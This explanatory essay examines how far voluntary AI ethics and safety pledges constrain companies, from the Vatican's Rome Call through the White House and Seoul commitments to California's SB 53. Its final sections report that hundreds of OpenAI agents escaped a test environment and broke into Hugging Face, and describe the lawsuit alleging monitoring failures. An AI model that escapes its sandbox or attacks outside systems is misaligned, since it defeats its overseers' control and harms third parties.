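On 28 February 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, along with the Italian government, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican bioethics body that had drafted it. Its principles cover the technology companies' own products, which ought to make it easier to tell whether the companies kept them than it is with the oil executives' commitments. The oil executives, whom the Vatican had brought to Rome eight months earlier, had mostly agreed on what governments should do.

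### What the signatories agreed to

The core of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a list of six principles:

1. Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
2. Inclusion: developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit.
3. Responsibility: people who design and deploy AI must do so responsibly and openly.
4. Impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it.
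5. Reliability: people must be able to depend on AI systems to work.
6. Security and privacy: AI systems must be secure and protect their users' privacy.

None of the six principles contains a number, a date or a test. Strictly speaking, the signatories did not promise to follow them, but only "express their desire to work together" to promote the ethical use of AI, as the principles define it.

A few other sentences in the Rome Call are firmer. It requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine, which anyone could check by calling a company's helpline, and it forbids using AI to exploit people. The signatories also agreed that "new forms of regulation must be encouraged" for technologies that pose a greater risk to human rights, such as facial recognition, but they did not say what the rules should be or what companies should do until rules existed.

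Taken literally, the transparency principle would demand a great deal of Microsoft and IBM, which now sell large language models that the people who train them cannot fully explain. The words "in principle" give the companies a way out, because someone may one day be able to explain any system. *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (McCormick, 2020) reports that Stuart Madnick, a management professor at MIT, said on the day of the signing that nobody will disagree with the basic idea of transparency, but two people may mean very different things by it.

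Microsoft hosted representatives of the academy while they were drafting the text and gave them feedback. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president, said the partnership had grown out of his friendships with the companies' leaders, according to The Next Web. But in the organisers' press release, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), he says that joining commits companies to something that matters "in terms of costs" and in how they develop their products. If he was right, those costs should be visible in what Microsoft and IBM did next.

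### Who signed and who did not

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Microsoft, IBM, FAO, Italian government |
| January 2023 | Jewish and Muslim leaders |
| April 2024 | Cisco, which makes network equipment |
| July 2024 | Sixteen new signatories at a gathering of eleven world religions in Hiroshima |
| June 2025 | Qualcomm, which designs chips |
| October 2025 | Salesforce, which sells business software |

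The Jewish and Muslim leaders signed as part of what FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) calls an appeal by the three Abrahamic religions. Religious leaders do not build AI systems, so their signatures add to the Call's moral authority but do not bring any more AI development under it. At Hiroshima the organisers also added a text on generative AI, the kind that produces writing and images. The Holy See Press Office (2024) describes the ethical governance of generative AI as an "ongoing and iterative process". Some smaller organisations have joined too, including two American healthcare providers and a European consumer group.

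Microsoft, a very large supplier of AI, has signed the Rome Call, but most of the companies that train the strongest models never have. When Salesforce signed, the organisers' website listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the global technology leaders that had already endorsed the Call (Rome Call, 2025). The list did not include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or xAI, and the Rome Call news page, which runs to November 2026, shows no company joining since.

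The companies that did sign tended to describe it as confirming an existing commitment. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2020 that the signature "affirms our commitment". Qualcomm, according to a Rome Call press release, was "reinforcing" a commitment, and Salesforce was "deepening" one. Cisco reported on its news site that its six existing AI principles were already largely aligned with the Call's. If these descriptions are accurate, the companies promised what they were already doing, and the Call constrained them very little.

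### Why nobody checks

The conditions on the Rome Call's *Join Us* page go beyond the text of the Call. An organisation must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call and report on what it has done, and it should not have done anything incompatible with the principles. In return, the organisers admit it to a network and publicise its endorsement. The conditions don't set a deadline for the reports, name anyone to check them or include a procedure for removing a signatory. By comparison, the UN Global Compact expels companies that don't send a report, though it never checks whether the reports are true.

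In April 2021 Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation to promote the Call. Its aims include raising money. The foundation lists five officers (a president, a scientific director, a coordinator, a project manager and someone for communications) and is too small to inspect a company like Microsoft.

Father Paolo Benanti, scientific director of the foundation behind the Rome Call, told Cisco's news site that the Call "is not about evaluation or compliance". He called it "an offer of value" for people and companies to take up voluntarily, and said the best outcome would be for it to disappear because nobody needed it any more. This is close to the view that Georg Kell and John Ruggie took of the Global Compact, and it has some merit. A company that expects an inspection may refuse to join, and then the Church would have no dialogue with it. But without published reports, the organisers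 cannot know whether they have persuaded anyone or whether the Call is still needed.

Benanti likened an ethical foundation for AI to Central Park in New York, land that the city kept from developers and that now adds value to everything around it. The comparison is awkward for his case because the city used its public powers to acquire the land and did not wait for developers to volunteer.

### Ethics rules at Microsoft and IBM

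IBM and Microsoft both had written principles before they signed. IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018, and has an AI Ethics Board that governs its internal processes, training and risk assessments. Microsoft's AI principles were online by 1 February 2019, according to the access date in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of such guidelines. The Next Web wrote in 2020 that the Call's values were already common in corporate programmes, including Microsoft's.

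The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a case study of IBM by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University's ethics centre. According to the summary, IBM's ethics system consists of an ethics board, repeated staff training, and software tools for detecting bias and explaining a program's decisions. The Rome Call is mentioned as an example of promoting AI for social good, next to a charitable science programme. That placement is reasonable and suggests that the researchers saw the Call as outreach.

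When they signed the Call, both companies said they had turned down business because they were uncomfortable with how a customer wanted to use their technology, according to Fudzilla. IBM's John Kelly, who signed for the company, added that about a third of the ethics questions it faced had no obvious answer. Refusing a paying customer is a constraint, but these refusals came before the signing, so they can't be a result of it. The Next Web cited Microsoft's claim to have cut off significant sales as an example of poor transparency.

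In the same week, IBM announced a deal with the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome, which belongs to the Holy See, to speed up the diagnosis and treatment of brain tumours. Nothing suggests that the deal and the signature depended on each other, and the deal may well help sick children. But it gave one of the Holy See's own institutions a business relationship with a company whose conduct the Holy See, as the pledge's endorser, might one day have to criticise.

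### Facial recognition

IBM's first big decision after signing looks like a success for the Call. On 8 June 2020, just over three months later, IBM (2020) told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Facial recognition was the one technology the Call had singled out. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive, wrote that the company opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

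Krishna did not mention the Call, though. He wrote about the deaths of George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and about IBM's own 2018 principles. Protests against police racism were taking place across the United States at the time. Within days Amazon, which had never signed the Call, announced a one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition service, and a year later it extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Since two signatories, IBM and Microsoft, and a non-signatory all pulled back in the same month, the protests are a much more likely cause than the Call.

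IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. Within months the company had a £7 million contract to supply Britain's Home Office with a system for searching police records and matching biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. In 2023 it signed another, worth £54.7 million, for a national biometrics platform. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the work was to begin with fingerprints, followed by facial matching for immigration officials and then for the police. The system would compare one photograph with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM itself had described this "one-to-many" matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

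IBM denied any conflict. A spokesman said that the platform was not general-purpose, was not used for mass surveillance and could not take in video, which is normally needed to pick out faces in a crowd. Checking a suspect's photograph does differ from scanning a street, but Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no one-to-many use is compatible with human rights law. By then, the blog post in which Krishna announced the 2020 decision was gone from IBM's website. TechSpot dates its removal to early 2022.

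Both sides in this argument used Krishna's letter because its wording was specific enough to dispute. Nobody in Wilding's report mentioned the Rome Call, and it would not have helped the critics. IBM had agreed only that regulation of facial recognition "must be encouraged", and in September 2020 it did so by asking for American export controls on the technology. A company can therefore sell face matching to the police without breaking its pledge to the Vatican. IBM renewed its commitment to the Call at Hiroshima about a year after it signed the larger contract.

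### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. On 25 September Smith told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

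Smith gives his reasons at some length in the memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he says the company has applied this principle everywhere for more than two decades. He also mentions the business value of customers' trust and thanks the Guardian. He does not mention the Rome Call, which he had signed in person and had praised at Hiroshima the year before.

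This decision looks more like a constraint than any other that Microsoft or IBM has taken since 2020, because Microsoft stopped supplying a government customer. Press reporting forced it to act. Microsoft would not look at its customer's data, so its review relied on business records such as accounts and emails, and Smith admitted that the journalists' sources had information the company could not get. Staff also put pressure on Microsoft, and in August 2025 workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters. As with Polaroid in 1970, the pressure came from employees and publicity, and no moral authority was involved.

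The Call would have been a poor fit for this case anyway. Its privacy principle protects "users", and the user of Azure was the military unit, not the people whose calls it stored. A critic could have appealed to the Call's broader language about dignity and exploitation, but Microsoft's own terms of service already explicitly banned the conduct.

Human Rights Watch (2025) called the decision "an important first step". The review ended in June 2026 with promises of stronger human rights governance (Nagraj, 2026, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review*). These include stricter checks on security customers around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Adelson (2026), in a Hebrew report for Ynet. A year after the encampment, its organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, 2026, *One year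 after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*).

### The encyclical of 2026

Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, addressed human dignity in the age of AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of papal teaching and, unlike the Rome Call, is not signed by companies. Leo presented the text, which is about 42,300 words long, on 25 May 2026 and said that AI "needs to be disarmed".

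Much of the document bears on companies. Leo wants robust regulation and wants developers to put the common good ahead of profit. He asks for public oversight of how data and technology are used and for the strictest ethical limits on AI in war. To counter exploitation in the digital economy, he asks for transparent supply chains, ethical checks by companies and cooperation among platforms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, reads the whole document as a new statement of corporate social responsibility, the tradition that produced the Global Compact.

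The Vatican wanted an AI company at the launch, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke there. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that sometimes conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" and for informed critics who would tell the companies when they were failing. He also named three questions on which he thought the Church's voice was most needed: how to share AI's gains with the world's poor, what human flourishing would look like, and what the models themselves are.

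Olah's remarks were franker than anything the oil executives said in 2019, and they amount to an argument against trusting an AI company's good intentions. But he didn't commit Anthropic to anything, so critics can quote the speech against the company but can't accuse it of breaking a promise.

### The dispute over machine consciousness

In late September, New York Times religion correspondent Elizabeth Dias reported that Olah had nearly stayed away, and several Catholic and general outlets retold her account. According to a Catholic commentator's summary (Hale, 2026), Cardinal Michael Czerny first invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Vatican officials had picked the company because it seemed to put ethics first. Amodei declined, and Olah accepted instead. Days before the launch, Olah read an advance copy and proposed withdrawing because Leo had written that AI systems "do not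 undergo experiences" and feel neither joy nor pain.

Two participants quoted by the Times said Olah's team later pressed the pope's advisers in private to treat machine consciousness as a real possibility. The passage stayed in, but Olah still raised the subject in his speech. He told the audience that his researchers kept finding internal states in the models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he did not know what this meant.

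Those involved have said little. Anthropic declined to give the Times details of the conversations, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Anthropic has been lobbying the Vatican to consider AI consciousness* (2026). The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah said he chose to support the event despite his disagreement and felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. Leo thanked him by name at the launch for coming.

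The Times also described a longer campaign in which Anthropic had, since autumn 2025, held private meetings and calls with religious scholars to suggest that its Claude models might be conscious or might matter morally in their own right. Many of the scholars had signed nondisclosure agreements. After one dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant, the guests took home a coffee mug and a bound copy of the document that sets out Claude's values. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that the company was "wining & dining them to the max". Hale thinks Olah acted in good faith but that asking the Vatican to reconsider showed how little Silicon Valley understands the Church.

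The nondisclosure agreements matter more here than the dinners. Technology companies routinely ask visitors to sign them, and Anthropic may have wanted to show its guests unreleased work. But a theologian who has signed one may be unable to tell the public what the company said, which makes it harder to be the outspoken critic Olah asked for in Rome.

### What companies promised the religious leaders they met

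In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters for two days. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, and had a private dinner with senior researchers. Four participants told the Washington Post that the staff wanted advice on steering Claude's moral and spiritual development, on how it should answer grieving people, and on whether it could be a "child of God" (Business Report, 2026).

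A participant who wrote about the meeting for AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, remembers an Anthropic employee admitting that "we can't answer these big questions ourselves". Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that the company seemed to realise its power was outstripping its "in-house wisdom". According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, Green said that some guests had at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and allies of President Trump had accused it of lobbying for excessive regulation. Green came away thinking the staff were sincere.

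OpenAI joined Anthropic at the "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable that spring, and by October executives were seeking the views of leaders of various faiths, according to Fauria. The participants in the Anthropic meeting say the company asked for advice, but they do not claim that it agreed to follow any. Google's 2019 advisory council had the same weakness, since the company's researchers were free to ignore it.

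The firmest demand of 2026 came from outside the companies. On 16 July more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates, inspired by the encyclical, signed a declaration in Rome that called on governments and corporations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", where "frontier AI" means the most advanced systems. They had just met for three days at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026) describes individuals signing, so the declaration binds no company.

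### Who gains from the contact

Sceptics argue that the companies gain standing. In 2020 The Next Web reported critics' fears that programmes like the Rome Call were a way to deflect regulation, when the European Union was already planning rules for AI. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues more broadly that corporate AI principles, including Microsoft's and IBM's, use the language of "ethics" to present political choices as technical matters, which leaves less room to challenge them. Gizmodo criticises Anthropic more mildly, describing its work on the welfare of AI models as part soul-searching and part marketing for a company that has positioned itself as the industry's conscience.

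People closer to the Church tend to think the influence runs the other way. Green said in 2020 that many people in the technology industry, Catholic or not, are interested in what the Church has to say, and Madnick thought the Church might have enough of a platform to get people's attention. Scheffer sees the encyclical as a powerful voice filling a gap in leadership. Hale takes Leo's public thanks to Olah as a sign that the Vatican wants to keep talking, but on its own terms.

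Both readings can be true, and the second is surely right about attention. There is less evidence about conduct. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, so if the signatories hoped the Call would prevent a law there, it failed. Microsoft and IBM did not credit the Call with any of the decisions described here. Any influence the Church has through private advice would be harder to see. If something a priest said in March changed how Claude answers a widow, the effect would be real, but probably nobody outside Anthropic could detect it.

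### Leo's call for institutions

On 30 October 2026 Leo spoke at the Vatican to AI researchers and other experts. The hosts included the Pontifical Academy for Life, which had drafted the Rome Call, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He told them that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put the ethical principles into practice. According to the Associated Press, he wanted decisions about AI to be open to examination and challenge, with remedies for people harmed by them. He also repeated that machines are tools and should have no legal status as persons, so the spring's lobbying had evidently not changed his mind.

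The academy left independent oversight and remedies for harm out of the Rome Call in 2020, and Benanti said they were not its purpose. Leo did not say which institutions should provide them or whether companies should have to submit to them. On 16 November the academy signed an agreement with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace to cooperate on the ethics of AI, mainly through dialogue between religions.

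## Safety commitments AI companies have made to governments and the public

AI companies have made more specific promises to governments than they made in the Rome Call. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. A government probably has less moral authority than a pope, but it can propose a law if companies fall short. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

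### The White House commitments

The companies promised:

1. to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous abilities and flaws, which is called red-teaming;
2. to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. to protect the weights of unreleased models (the files that hold a trained model, which a thief could copy and run);
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
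5. to mark audio and images made by AI so that people can recognise them;
6. to publish each model's abilities, limits and appropriate uses;
7. to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text applied its promises about particular models only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this meant that a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its products. The September text was stricter because it compared each company's new models with that company's own best model. Neither version named a monitor or a penalty, and only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything.

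### How sixteen companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the White House text. They looked for answers only in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not in press reports or leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

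The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
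| Rewarding outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Weight security is a good commitment to work through, because it has only three questions and the answers are fairly concrete. These are the five companies that clearly scored something:

| Company | Keeps weights in a secure environment | Has a programme to detect insider threats | Limits access to staff who need it | Score |
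|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |

Anthropic earned its first point by describing controls that require two people to act together, and its second because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy didn't specify that its tools for managing access covered the weights. The gap may be only in the policy's wording. Ten other companies scored zero on all three questions.

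The table above gives two averages because Wang and colleagues report two different scores for the sixteenth company, Palantir. They list it among the companies with 0% in their text but give it 100% in their detailed scores. The average is 17%, the figure in their summary, if Palantir is scored at 0%, and 23% if it is scored at 100%.

The 92% average for marking AI-made content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received all four points. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way, and without those questions its score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment.

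Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they gave their trust and safety teams real power. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### Why the scores do not measure constraint

A "yes" means the researchers found a company's own document showing that it did what the question asked. A "no" may mean the company did nothing, or that it acted but published nothing about it. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, because describing exactly how they guard their model weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think most companies could disclose more without harming themselves.

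The larger problem is that the study has no baseline, so some of its points are not evidence that the pledges constrained companies. The researchers' automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. Adobe received a point for having founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, an alliance for labelling digital images, in 2019. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. All 16 companies earned the point for publishing their models' abilities, which companies also do to advertise.

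Differences between signatories also suggest a selection effect. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wealthier companies with larger safety teams would probably have scored higher on the same questions in 2022, before any company had signed.

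The researchers also scored generously, giving credit for any step in the right direction even when the company was doing something else that undermined that progress. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

These companies at least had less control over the test than the signatories of the Sullivan Principles, who paid their monitor and helped write its questionnaire. To measure constraint, someone would need the same 30 answers for early 2023, and for developers that never signed. Wang and colleagues make a simpler request, that each signatory report six months after a pledge what it did and whether it would have done it anyway. They recommend as a model the web page where Anthropic matches its actions to its commitments. Such a page makes a company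 easier to check, but it can't show which actions the company had planned before it signed.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding pledge. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) began with 16 signatories, including the Chinese company Zhipu, Mistral of France and xAI, none of which had signed the White House commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

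The promise to halt dangerous models is a deep one, because keeping it might mean abandoning a product worth billions of dollars. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the promise but thought governments would have to back it with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

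Four more companies have since signed, bringing the total to 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts 12 that have published a framework. METR's latest breakdown, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories without one as of December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had clearly done what they promised.

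The pledge probably caused some of those twelve to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it required little new of them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, just before the Paris meeting. Without the deadline, four competitors would be unlikely to finish such documents within days of one another. Writing a framework is much easier than halting a model, so the timing shows only that the easiest part of the pledge had an effect.

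Nobody has an official duty to check the rest of these commitments. METR says that listing a framework doesn't mean it endorses the contents. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing the details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The accusation brought Google some bad press. No signatory has lost its place on the British government's list for failing to publish a framework.

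### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can also change a voluntary pledge they find inconvenient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened a published safety promise since the start of 2025, and each gave competition as a reason.

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It promised not to pursue certain applications, including weapons and tools for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The promise seems to have constrained Google that October, when it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

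On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list and instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. Their argument has some force if otherwise only less scrupulous companies would supply the armed forces of democracies. But critics could have checked the old promise by asking whether Google was building a weapon, while the new one depends on what Google considers appropriate.

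OpenAI's change was narrower. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

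The reasoning is that once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI adds little danger by releasing a similar one. That may be true of a single release, but if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for all.

Anthropic accepted the tightest limits on itself. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities.

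There is some evidence that this policy constrained the company. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters against help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's next level. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had amended the policy so that the security standard for that level no longer covered some insiders who might steal the weights.

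On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such commitment to pause. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with a chapter, "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", which separates what Anthropic thinks every developer should do from what it will do alone. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

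Anthropic (2026) said the new version came from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and would make the company's decisions more transparent. The new policy provides for regular risk reports and sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, so outsiders may find it easier to check than the old one, though it gives them less to hold the company to.

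According to the AI blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitment, and some conclude that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Others reply that Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy as it learned. Both groups are right about the facts. Anthropic did reserve the right to revise the policy, but few readers in 2023 would have guessed that this let it drop its promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise.

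In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, deeper promises are harder to sustain, which helps explain why this promise was dropped first. A pause would have been the deepest promise any AI company had made, and Anthropic had no agreement with its competitors that they could enforce. Its stated reasons amount to saying that a single company can't keep such a promise alone and that a law would have to bind its rivals too.

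### Laws that enforce a company's promise

Governments have begun to write such laws, borrowing from the voluntary pledges. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This counts in favour of the pledges, since they gave legislators something to make compulsory.

| Law | Duty | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
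|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; make no misleading statements about compliance | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
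| AI Act (European Union) | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of the largest models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Deception law (federal and state) | Do not mislead the public or customers | Varies; $2,500 per violation in California | Several states suing OpenAI |

SB 53 applies most directly to promises because it enforces rules that the companies write themselves. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston told Fortune, as quoted in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026.

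The first public accusation shows why exact wording matters. In February the Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, and committed to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under its Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says those tests do not cover loss of control, which had by then become the most pressing danger.

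None of these accusations appears to have led to a penalty yet. SB 53 also has two large gaps. A company may weaken its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, so the law would not have stopped any of the three rewritings described above. The threshold for reporting incidents is also high, and a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's officials found that this did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

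Industry lobbying helps explain the gaps. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and legislators gave up some safety and liability provisions to pass SB 53 (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is a clear example of a company trying to use a voluntary signature in place of a legal duty. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

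Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Fines can reach 3% of yearly turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, 600 times the most that California can demand for one violation of SB 53. The European Commission has had the power to fine these companies for only four months, so it is not yet clear how willing it is to do so.

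Deception law is much older and covers promises on any subject. The Federal Trade Commission Act bars companies from misleading consumers about things that matter to them, and most states have a similar law. In 2011 the Commission accused Facebook under this law of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled without paying a fine but accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

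Courts usually don't treat vague boasts as deception, so more precise promises carry more legal risk. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "we take safety seriously" to a commitment that anyone can check. SB 53 counters this incentive by requiring a published framework, though it lets the company decide how exact most of it is.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days.

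In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta relies partly on promises he says OpenAI broke. He alleges that the company repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He calls these statements misleading and says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

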